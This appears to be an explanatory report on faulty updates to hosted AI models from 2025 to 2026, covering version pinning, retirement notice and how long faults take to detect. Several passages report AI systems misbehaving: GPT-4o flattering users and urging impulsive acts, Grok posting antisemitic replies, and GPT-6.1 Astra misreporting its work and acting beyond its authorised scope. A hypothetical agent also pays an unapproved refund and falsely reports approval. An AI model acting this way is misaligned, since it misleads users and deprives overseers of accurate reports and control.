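On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledges that this behaviour raises safety concerns, including about mental health. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used this model that weekend.

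OpenAI makes updates like this by post-training, or training an existing model further to change how it responds. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals are used to score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

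An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal subtracts two points from a flattering answer's score, and two new signals each add a point and a half. The answer still loses half a point if only one new signal is used, but it gains a point if both are, so training encourages flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Results on its standard tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their concern, and it released the model because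 users had responded well. It now says that this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. CrowdStrike's checking program similarly missed the fault in its update because it never compared the new rules with the sensor code.

An A/B test is also a small staged rollout, so its favourable result here is some evidence that a behavioural failure can pass through every stage when nobody measures the relevant behaviour.

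OpenAI watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The old version was back about four days after the new one had reached everyone. OpenAI could roll back the model from its own servers, which was much easier than visiting crashed computers one by one.

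OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes, test for sycophancy before each launch, and treat problems such as deception or unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good.

### xAI's Grok, July 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on the social network X that replies to users' posts. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code behind that account, which restored instructions the company had retired. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases unprompted, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying the update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot.

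xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changes. It identified three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of this mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

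Of these incidents, this one most resembles a faulty content update. A few lines of text, which probably looked harmless to whoever wrote them, changed the behaviour of a large system overnight. Unlike CrowdStrike, xAI does not seem to have intended to send the text at all. As Engadget reports it, xAI's explanation covers the instructions but not the testing, so it is hard to tell whether xAI tested the change and missed the problem or skipped the tests.

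The fault was also unusually easy to see because Grok's replies were public. Even so, xAI took at least three hours to switch the chatbot off after noticing the problem. The company says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and 16 hours after the release was about 3 p.m. The same instructions in a private assistant could easily have lasted longer, since each user would have seen only their own conversation.

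Musk first said, on 9 July, that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. The fuller statement about the reactivated instructions came later that week. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new system prompt.

### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in how the company served its Claude models. The serving software is the part of an AI service that customers know least about. Anthropic runs the models on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Customers were calling the same models as before, so pinning a model version would not have protected them.

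From 5 August 2025, a fault sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers that accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

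About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The fault affected a small share of requests, but coding agents send a lot of them. Even at the original rate of 0.8 percent, someone who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30 percent chance of hitting at least one error if the errors had fallen at random. In practice the errors clustered, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent of requests on Vertex AI.

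Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, and the company was still rolling it out on Bedrock when it published its account.

A different fault began on 25 August with a bad setting on the servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. It affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled it back. Customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI did not have this problem.

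The remaining fault most resembles CrowdStrike's dormant flaw. A large model runs across many chips, so the serving software has to compare results from all of them to find the most probable next tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so the steps could rank different tokens first. If a model gave "Paris" a 90 percent probability of being the next word, the software might discard "Paris" and pick from the remaining words. Anthropic added a workaround.

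On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed code to fix the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, which sometimes made a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. The bug's effect depended on how many requests a machine was processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

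Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after complaints that fitted the same pattern. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and manual checks, and releases changes to a small group first, so it took at least some precautions. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer can therefore miss a fault that makes the work slower or less reliable. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported as feedback.

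Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. By then, three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints confusing. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change, because the change looked routine.

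Anthropic's public statements changed as it learned more. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an early notice that described 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1, between 25 and 28 August. A notice of 9 September, quoted by Willison (2025), described a separate bug affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic's full account later listed three faults, one dating from 5 August. A customer who relied on the early notice would have rechecked less than three days of work.

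### Complaints about Codex, autumn 2025

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, after it launched GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. Its engineers spent a week investigating, and Tibo (2025) describes their findings on behalf of the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. They found no single large fault, but they did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse and that the model became less accurate when a long session went through compaction several times. They also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens the model can choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

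Changes in how people used Codex may have caused some of the decline. Over time, more sessions used compaction, and people connected Codex to more tools. When a customer's agent gets worse, the cause may therefore be a faulty change, a change in the customer's own habits, or both.

The team went through more than 100 reports a day, removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off), and moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup that customers had, but it missed another fault. Fitch, a developer outside OpenAI, reported the fault on 8 January 2026 and, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to a release of 1 October 2025. It altered some of the settings that Codex passed to other programs it started. Fitch writes that the system "just quietly falls back", with no obvious error messages, and the fault appeared only in certain setups.

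This fault was in a program that runs on the user's computer, so it is not quite the same as a change to a hosted model. But it is a good reason not to treat a provider's published list of faults as complete, even when the provider has looked hard for them.

### Anthropic's Claude Code changes, March and April 2026

About six months after its serving faults, Anthropic received another run of complaints, this time mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product layer. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The changes did not affect the API, so a program like the retailer's, which calls the model directly, would not have had these problems.

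On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent on most tasks at medium effort but much faster. Anthropic thought this trade-off was worthwhile and explained it to users in the program, but users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April, 34 days after the change. The tests had correctly detected the loss of intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged how much customers would mind.

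The change of 26 March failed because of an ordinary bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. It also stores processed text for a while to make the next request cheaper. This stored text expired if a user left a session idle for over an hour, and Anthropic meant to save users money at that point by deleting the old reasoning once. Instead, the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of that record, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The deletions also repeatedly prevented the program from reusing stored text, which is probably why some people reached their usage limits faster than they expected.

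This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had gone idle, which tests can easily leave out. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April, after 15 days. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

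On 16 April, Anthropic added a short instruction to the system prompt to make the model less wordy. It set limits of 25 words between uses of tools and 100 words in the final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction in place. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

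A drop of that size is hard to tell from chance. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and a model has a 70 percent chance of completing each one. If an engineer ran the test twice without changing anything, the two scores would differ by 3 percentage points or more about three times in ten. A larger test or many repeated runs can detect a real drop that small, but they cost more and take longer, so a company might understandably skip them for two sentences of text. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

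As in 2025, the faults overlapped, and neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use reproduced them at first. The company has promised to have more staff use the exact public version, as OpenAI did during its Codex investigation, and to release changes more gradually when they might make the model less intelligent. Gradual release should help with a bug like the lost reasoning, provided the first group includes people who leave sessions idle.

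### Faults that later models inherited

In the cases so far, each provider had an earlier version or setting that it could restore, but this is not always true. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. The habit was mostly harmless, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains its origin in useful detail.

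ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal OpenAI used to train its models to perform it unintentionally favored mentions of goblins and gremlins. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers that mentioned either creature scored higher than answers to the same problem that did not. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as ChatGPT's other responses.

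But the habit of mentioning goblins also grew in answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks that training on one style affected the others, and that some of the model's own answers containing goblins then went into the data for further training. It retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it showed the same habit. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress it, because going back to an older model would have meant losing all the new model's other improvements.

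The goblin mentions did little harm, but a slight tendency to trust customers' stories could spread between models in the same way and would be harder to spot than a distinctive word. OpenAI first measured the mentions in November 2025, and only because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked for them to be included in a check of verbal tics.

Smaller corrections continued through 2026, including the image-encoding fix in September. In December, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reported another fix, after ChatGPT had stopped using people's names unless explicitly asked to. OpenAI said it had overcorrected when it instructed an earlier model to use names less often.

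### GPT-6.1 Astra, the release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI's tests found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. The model was expected to power both ChatGPT and Codex (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). OpenAI cancelled the release, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

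GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse in two respects, according to Pearl (2026), *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it had improved on "laziness", a tendency to give up too easily. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult.

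For the retailer, a lazy model might decline to look up an order, while an overeager one might pay a refund that needed a manager's approval and then falsely report that the manager had approved it. The overeager model is clearly worse, but a test that counted only completed complaints could easily score it higher.

In April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for the behaviour that went wrong in GPT-4o, and it gave favourable numbers more weight than its testers' unease. In September 2026, it had tests for the relevant behaviour and cancelled a planned release because of the results. This change is encouraging. It counts against the strongest version of the argument that commercial pressure will make suppliers skip precautions, since cancelling a flagship model presumably costs more than delaying a content update.

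But GPT-6.1 Astra was a major new model, and companies examine those more closely than changes to default settings or load balancing. Most of the faults above came from changes that looked small. OpenAI also seems to have made the decision to scrap Astra alone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for that decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The decision to release the GPT-4o update was also OpenAI's.

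### What the companies' accounts leave out

Almost all of these incidents come from what three companies chose to disclose. Anthropic says that it does not typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, and that it made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the faults. This record can't be used to calculate how often a pushed update goes wrong, because it lacks the total number of changes that providers made and the number of faults that they never found or never announced.

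The sample probably favours faults that annoyed many people who could describe the problem. Programmers use coding agents all day and complain in public when the agents get worse. A model that approves slightly too many refunds has no similar group of users to report the fault. If faults of that kind go unnoticed for longer, the times to reversal below understate the true average. A provider might also not write up a tiny fault that it fixed within an hour, which would bias the times upward.

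Complaints are not a reliable substitute for disclosure. Willison remarked in 2025 that people who say a model has got worse often turn out to be wrong. In April 2026, however, Willison concluded that the complaints about Claude Code had been right. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) blames the software around the models rather than the models themselves.

The shares are also hard to compare because some are shares of requests and others are shares of sessions or users. They measure exposure to the faults rather than the resulting harm. OpenAI does not estimate how many people acted on bad advice from GPT-4o, and Anthropic does not estimate how much faulty code its customers kept.

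Time to reversal in the table is the time from a change's release until the provider withdrew or fixed it. CrowdStrike withdrew its file faster than any of the AI companies reversed their changes, although its customers then had days of repairs to do. All the AI failures listed are behavioural, but the table is poor evidence of how often faulty AI changes crash a service, because it relies on accounts the companies wrote to explain bad behaviour or answer complaints about quality.

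| Incident | Kind of change | Share affected | Time to reversal | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Content update | About 8.5 million devices, under 1 percent of Windows machines | 78 minutes to withdraw; 10 days until about 99 percent of sensors were online | Crash |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model weights | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users | About 4 days after full release | Behavioural |
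| Grok, July 2025 | Code change that restored old instructions | Grok's replies on X; no share available | 16 hours | Behavioural |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers, August 2025 | Serving software | 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16 percent in the worst hour; peak of 0.18 percent on Bedrock | 30 days to first fix; 42 days to finish on Anthropic's platforms and Vertex AI; longer on Bedrock | Behavioural |
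| Claude stray characters, August 2025 | Serving software | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | About 3 days for Opus; 8 days for Sonnet 4 | Behavioural |
| Claude token selection, August 2025 | Serving software | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 9 days for Haiku 3.5; 17 days for Opus 3 | Behavioural |
| Codex language switching, autumn 2025 | Serving software | Under 0.25 percent of sessions | Unknown start date; fix under way on 31 October | Behavioural |
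| Goblins, from November 2025 | Model weights | All of ChatGPT to some degree; two-thirds of mentions in the 2.5 percent of responses from Nerdy | No rollback; about 4 months until OpenAI retired Nerdy, and the habit continued in GPT-5.5 | Behavioural |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, March 2026 | Default setting | Users who kept the default, which most did | 34 days | Behavioural |
| Claude Code lost reasoning, March 2026 | Product-layer software | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 15 days | Behavioural |
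| Claude Code word limits, April 2026 | System prompt | Claude Code users on three models; 3 percent drop on one test | 4 days | Behavioural |

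## How many dependent systems one change can reach at once

CrowdStrike's faulty file went to every Windows machine that was running the sensor and online during the 78 minutes the file was being distributed. A change to a hosted model may reach only some of the provider's customers, depending on which part of the service the provider changes, how many customers have pinned a version, and how far the rollout gets before somebody stops it.

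The providers' documentation shows that customers can ask for yesterday's model under many model names, so Bassill's claim that they cannot is true only of some. If it were true of all of them, pinning would be useless and every change would eventually reach everyone.

### What a pinned version leaves open

On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed several floating names for its audio and video models to newer versions. It also listed the dated names that customers could use to keep the previous versions. In November 2026, OpenAI still offered developers a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

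But pinning a model version mainly fixes the weights. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster by optimising its serving software, and said that the weights had not changed. In March it fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image processing and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Both changes took effect under existing model names, and OpenAI did not mention any way to refuse them. That is fine for improvements, but Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 reached customers the same way.

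A provider can also change a model's safety filters while keeping the model's name. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and suspended it three days later, after a government order. Anthropic restored it under the same name on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic notifies the user. So a customer who requests Fable 5 may get an answer from a different model, even if Fable 5's weights haven't changed.

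Google's model names are less firmly tied to specific models. In mid-2026, its developer documentation said that stable models "usually don't change" and advised most production applications to name one, giving "gemini-3.5-flash" as its example. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for that name to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had come out only eight weeks earlier. Google's release notes contain no advance warning of either change, though it may have emailed customers. Bassill is right about these names, because a customer who requests the older model now gets the newer one.

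Google also sells its models to businesses through Google Cloud, where the same names may have kept referring to the older models for longer. The *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed both older models as supported on 16 November. How long a pin lasts may therefore depend on where the customer buys the model.

### Floating names and chat products

OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the latest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it again on 24 November 2026. OpenAI's changelog gives no dated names for earlier versions of "chat-latest". Google switched its equivalent, "gemini-flash-latest", to a new version twice in the first half of 2026, in January and May. The January version was a preview that Google had not yet declared stable. Google promises to email customers two weeks before each such change, which gives them time to test the new version and switch to a specific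 model name if it performs badly.

Customers who call a model directly avoid many of the changes that providers make to their chat and coding products. The retailer's program uses neither ChatGPT's system prompt nor Claude Code's default settings, so a bad edit to either would not affect its refunds.

New weights for a chat product can also reach systems built on the API, because an API model name may point to the same weights. If OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o reached the API in April 2025, it was most likely under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest". Later names of this kind pointed to whatever model ChatGPT was using, so this one probably did too, but OpenAI's changelog does not make clear whether it received the faulty version. Developers who had pinned the November 2024 version of GPT-4o would have kept weights five months older than the faulty ones. OpenAI has since retired "chatgpt-4o-latest",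 setting its removal for February 2026.

This separation between products and the API is weakening because providers now sell parts of the product layer to developers as well. OpenAI's Agents API, released in September 2026, lets developers rent the software that surrounds the model in Codex, while OpenAI manages the sessions and compaction. When OpenAI changed the compaction default in October, the change reached every developer who had not set that option. Google has a similar service, the Antigravity agent, and made Gemini 4 Hydrogen its default model on 12 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. Developers who rent an agent have less to build, but faults in more of the provider's software can affect them.

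### How long a pin lasts

Pinning a model version does not stop the provider from retiring it. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. A customer therefore has about two months to choose a new model, test it and switch.

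OpenAI promises six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. On 14 October 2026, it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, which will shut down on 14 January 2027. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that this was less than the promised notice. OpenAI can give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but its list of retirements includes no such reason for these models.

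Google has given even less notice. On 18 September 2026, it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but told them that the models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. According to Releasebot, Google announced on 2 November that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October as its most capable model, but from 15 December requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google warns may use more tokens and take longer on complex tasks.

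| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests | How long some versions last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones; previews may get 2 weeks | They fail | GPT-5, 16 months; GPT-4o of August 2024, 29 months |
| Anthropic API | At least 60 days | They fail | Claude Opus 4.1, 12 months; Claude Haiku 3, 25 months |
| Google Gemini API | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro; 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon | For these models, they go to a newer model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 months; Gemini 4 Argon, 9 weeks |
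| Google Cloud | Google sets a date once a successor is out, and blocks new users a month before it | They typically fail | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 months |

Suppose the retailer overlooks the emails. If its model is from Anthropic or OpenAI, the refund program stops and returns an error on the published retirement date, which is a crash failure. If its model is from Google's developer service, the program may keep running with a different model deciding the refunds. Rerouting requests to another model avoids an outage, but it turns the retirement into a pushed update that reaches every customer still using the old model on the same day. The retailer would probably notice the error within hours but might not notice the new model at all.

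Even a customer who prepares may have to rewrite some code. Newer Claude models return an error if a program changes the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. A program that had changed it for years would fail on its first request to the replacement model. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash also changes how a program must handle tools.

Retiring models also concentrates customers on fewer models. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Customers who follow this advice will move from four models to one, so a fault in that model could affect all of them at once. GPT-6 Luna was one of the two models with the image-encoding bug that OpenAI fixed in September 2026. That bug would have reached more systems if these customers had already moved.

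Providers can also remove a model from a chat product while leaving it in the API. OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. LPCentre, a secondary source that gives few details, describes the removal as unexpected and says OpenAI then restored access. Two of the removed models, GPT-4o and o3, were still in OpenAI's API more than a year later, so programs that called them directly could still use them.

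### The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5

None of these notice periods helped Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

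The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people connected, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026).

This case shows that a hosted model can disappear for all its users at once, with no staging and regardless of which version name they had used. It was not a faulty update, however, and Anthropic disputed that the model was dangerous enough to recall. Customers who bought the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services were not protected, because Anthropic had to restore access there too. The failure was at least obvious, and customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept working.

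A provider that discovered a dangerous fault in its own model could withdraw it just as abruptly, and OpenAI's exception for safety concerns allows for this. A customer who plans for six months' notice should therefore also plan for getting only a few hours.

### Working out the reach

Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold about 80 percent of the market, which gives a rough idea of how far a fault at one provider could spread. The three average about 27 percent each, so the largest must have at least that much.

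Market share may be a poor guide to how many systems depend on a provider, though. If it measures spending, one large customer can count for as much as thousands of small ones. Because one program can depend on two providers, the providers' shares of dependent systems can also add up to more than 100 percent. Counting customers by seller can miss shared dependence too. Since June 2026, for example, customers have been able to buy OpenAI's models through Amazon, and counting them only as Amazon's customers would miss that they all depend on OpenAI's models.

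An example with assumed numbers shows how the reach of a fault depends on more than the provider's size. Suppose that 40 percent of all dependent systems use one provider, and that half of these call its models by floating names. The provider releases faulty weights under those names in stages, and catches the fault when it has moved a fifth of the affected systems. The fault has then reached

40% × 50% × 20% = 4%

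of all dependent systems. If the provider had moved everyone at once, as CrowdStrike did, the fault would have reached 20 percent. The other 20 percent that use this provider have pinned their versions and keep the old weights.

The pins do not help if the fault is in serving software that all the provider's models share. The reach is then 8 percent with staging and 40 percent without it. A fault in the system prompt of the provider's chat product reaches none of the systems that call the model directly, though it may reach many people.

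The figure of 4 percent also assumes that each system gets either the old version or the new one. A provider might instead send a fifth of all requests to the new version, whichever system they come from. A system that makes 20 requests would then have about a 99 percent chance of getting at least one answer from the faulty version. Almost all the unpinned systems would be affected, so the reach would be close to 20 percent, although only about one in five of their answers would come from the faulty version. Anthropic's misrouting fault of 2025 was a little like this, affecting many users through a small share of requests.

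Staging by customer therefore contains a fault better than staging by request, which spreads it thinly across customers. Spreading the fault may do less harm to each customer, but it also makes the fault harder for each to notice.

Staging helps only if the provider finds the fault before the rollout ends. In a steady five-day rollout, the provider has to find the fault within a day to limit it to a fifth of the dependent systems. OpenAI recognised the problem with its sycophantic GPT-4o update only after the rollout had finished.

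Faulty new weights would not necessarily reach every customer at once, because many customers can pin a version, at least for some months. A fault in shared serving software or safety filters, or a sudden withdrawal, would be more likely to affect everyone at once. Nobody seems to have published the share of customers who use floating names, which would be a better guide than market share to how far faulty weights could spread.

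### Which systems the change reaches

The percentage of machines affected, even if known exactly, is a poor measure of the damage. The CrowdStrike update hit a smaller share of Windows machines than the 4 percent in the example, but many of those machines ran critical services. A fault in a program popular with home users could have crashed ten times as many computers and caused less disruption.

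Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access when it was withdrawn. But the model was three days old, so few organisations could have built anything important that worked only with it. Losing a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would probably do more harm, even if it had a tenth as many users.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 dependent systems do something critical, such as directing ambulances. If a fault reaches 4 percent of systems at random, it has about a one in three chance of hitting at least one of the ten. If it reaches 20 percent, the chance is about nine in ten. Staging therefore helps a great deal, but few people would accept the remaining risk for ambulances.

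In practice, critical systems are probably less likely than others to get new weights that their operators didn't request, because both OpenAI and Google discourage the use of their "latest" model names in production. A provider can also start a rollout with its own staff and casual users, and leave hospitals until last. These measures don't protect critical systems from a fault in serving software that goes to everyone, and providers will eventually retire the models those systems have pinned.

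However, a provider may not know which systems are critical. A company that sells scheduling software to 300 hospitals may have a single account with the provider, and the provider would count it as one customer among many thousands. If the rollout reached that account early, all 300 hospitals would get the fault early too.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of several models, which combine each model with software tailored to clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources. A faulty change to that software would affect only a small part of OpenAI's business, but nearly all the wrong answers would be about someone's health.

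## How long a faulty change goes unnoticed

A provider can stop a faulty change only after someone notices it. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, while most of the AI faults of 2025 and 2026 lasted between three days and six weeks.

Part of the reason is that a crash is strong evidence of a fault. Working computers rarely show a blue screen, so if a dozen in one office show one on the same morning, something has gone wrong, and anyone there can see it. A bad refund is weak evidence, because the retailer's program gets 2 percent of complaints wrong even when it is working normally. To find out whether the model has got worse, the retailer has to check many decisions and estimate the error rate. Providers have the same difficulty, and Anthropic faced it again with the first complaints about Claude Code in March 2026.

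### How many outputs someone has to check

Suppose an agent completes 80 percent of its tasks, and an update lowers this to 77 percent. An engineer who tested each version on 100 tasks would see the worse version score higher about a quarter of the time.

The number of tasks needed for a reliable answer depends on how often the engineer is willing to be wrong. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when the two versions are equally good, and researchers usually set it at 5 percent. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size when it really exists, and researchers often aim for 80 percent. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula. In the simplest case, where each version does its own separate set of tasks, the number of tasks for each version is

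n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two success rates. The values of a and b come from the normal distribution, and are 1.96 for 5 percent significance and 0.84 for 80 percent power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. For success rates of 80 and 77 percent, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

or nearly 6,000 tasks in all.

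Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small decline takes many more scored tasks than detecting a large one. The table below assumes that the agent does 10,000 tasks a day, people can score 100 of them, and they have already scored enough of the old version's tasks for comparison.

| Success rate falls from 80 percent to | Outputs to score for each version | Time at 100 a day | Extra failures by then |
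|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 20 | A few hours | 800 |
| 70 percent | 290 | 3 days | 2,900 |
| 75 percent | 1,090 | 11 days | 5,500 |
| 77 percent | 2,940 | 29 days | 8,800 |
| 79 percent | 25,600 | 8 months | 25,600 |

A model that suddenly fails most of its tasks is almost as easy to spot as a crash. But as the last column shows, a smaller decline causes more failures in total before anyone can be confident that it is real, because halving the decline halves the number of extra failures per day but roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it.

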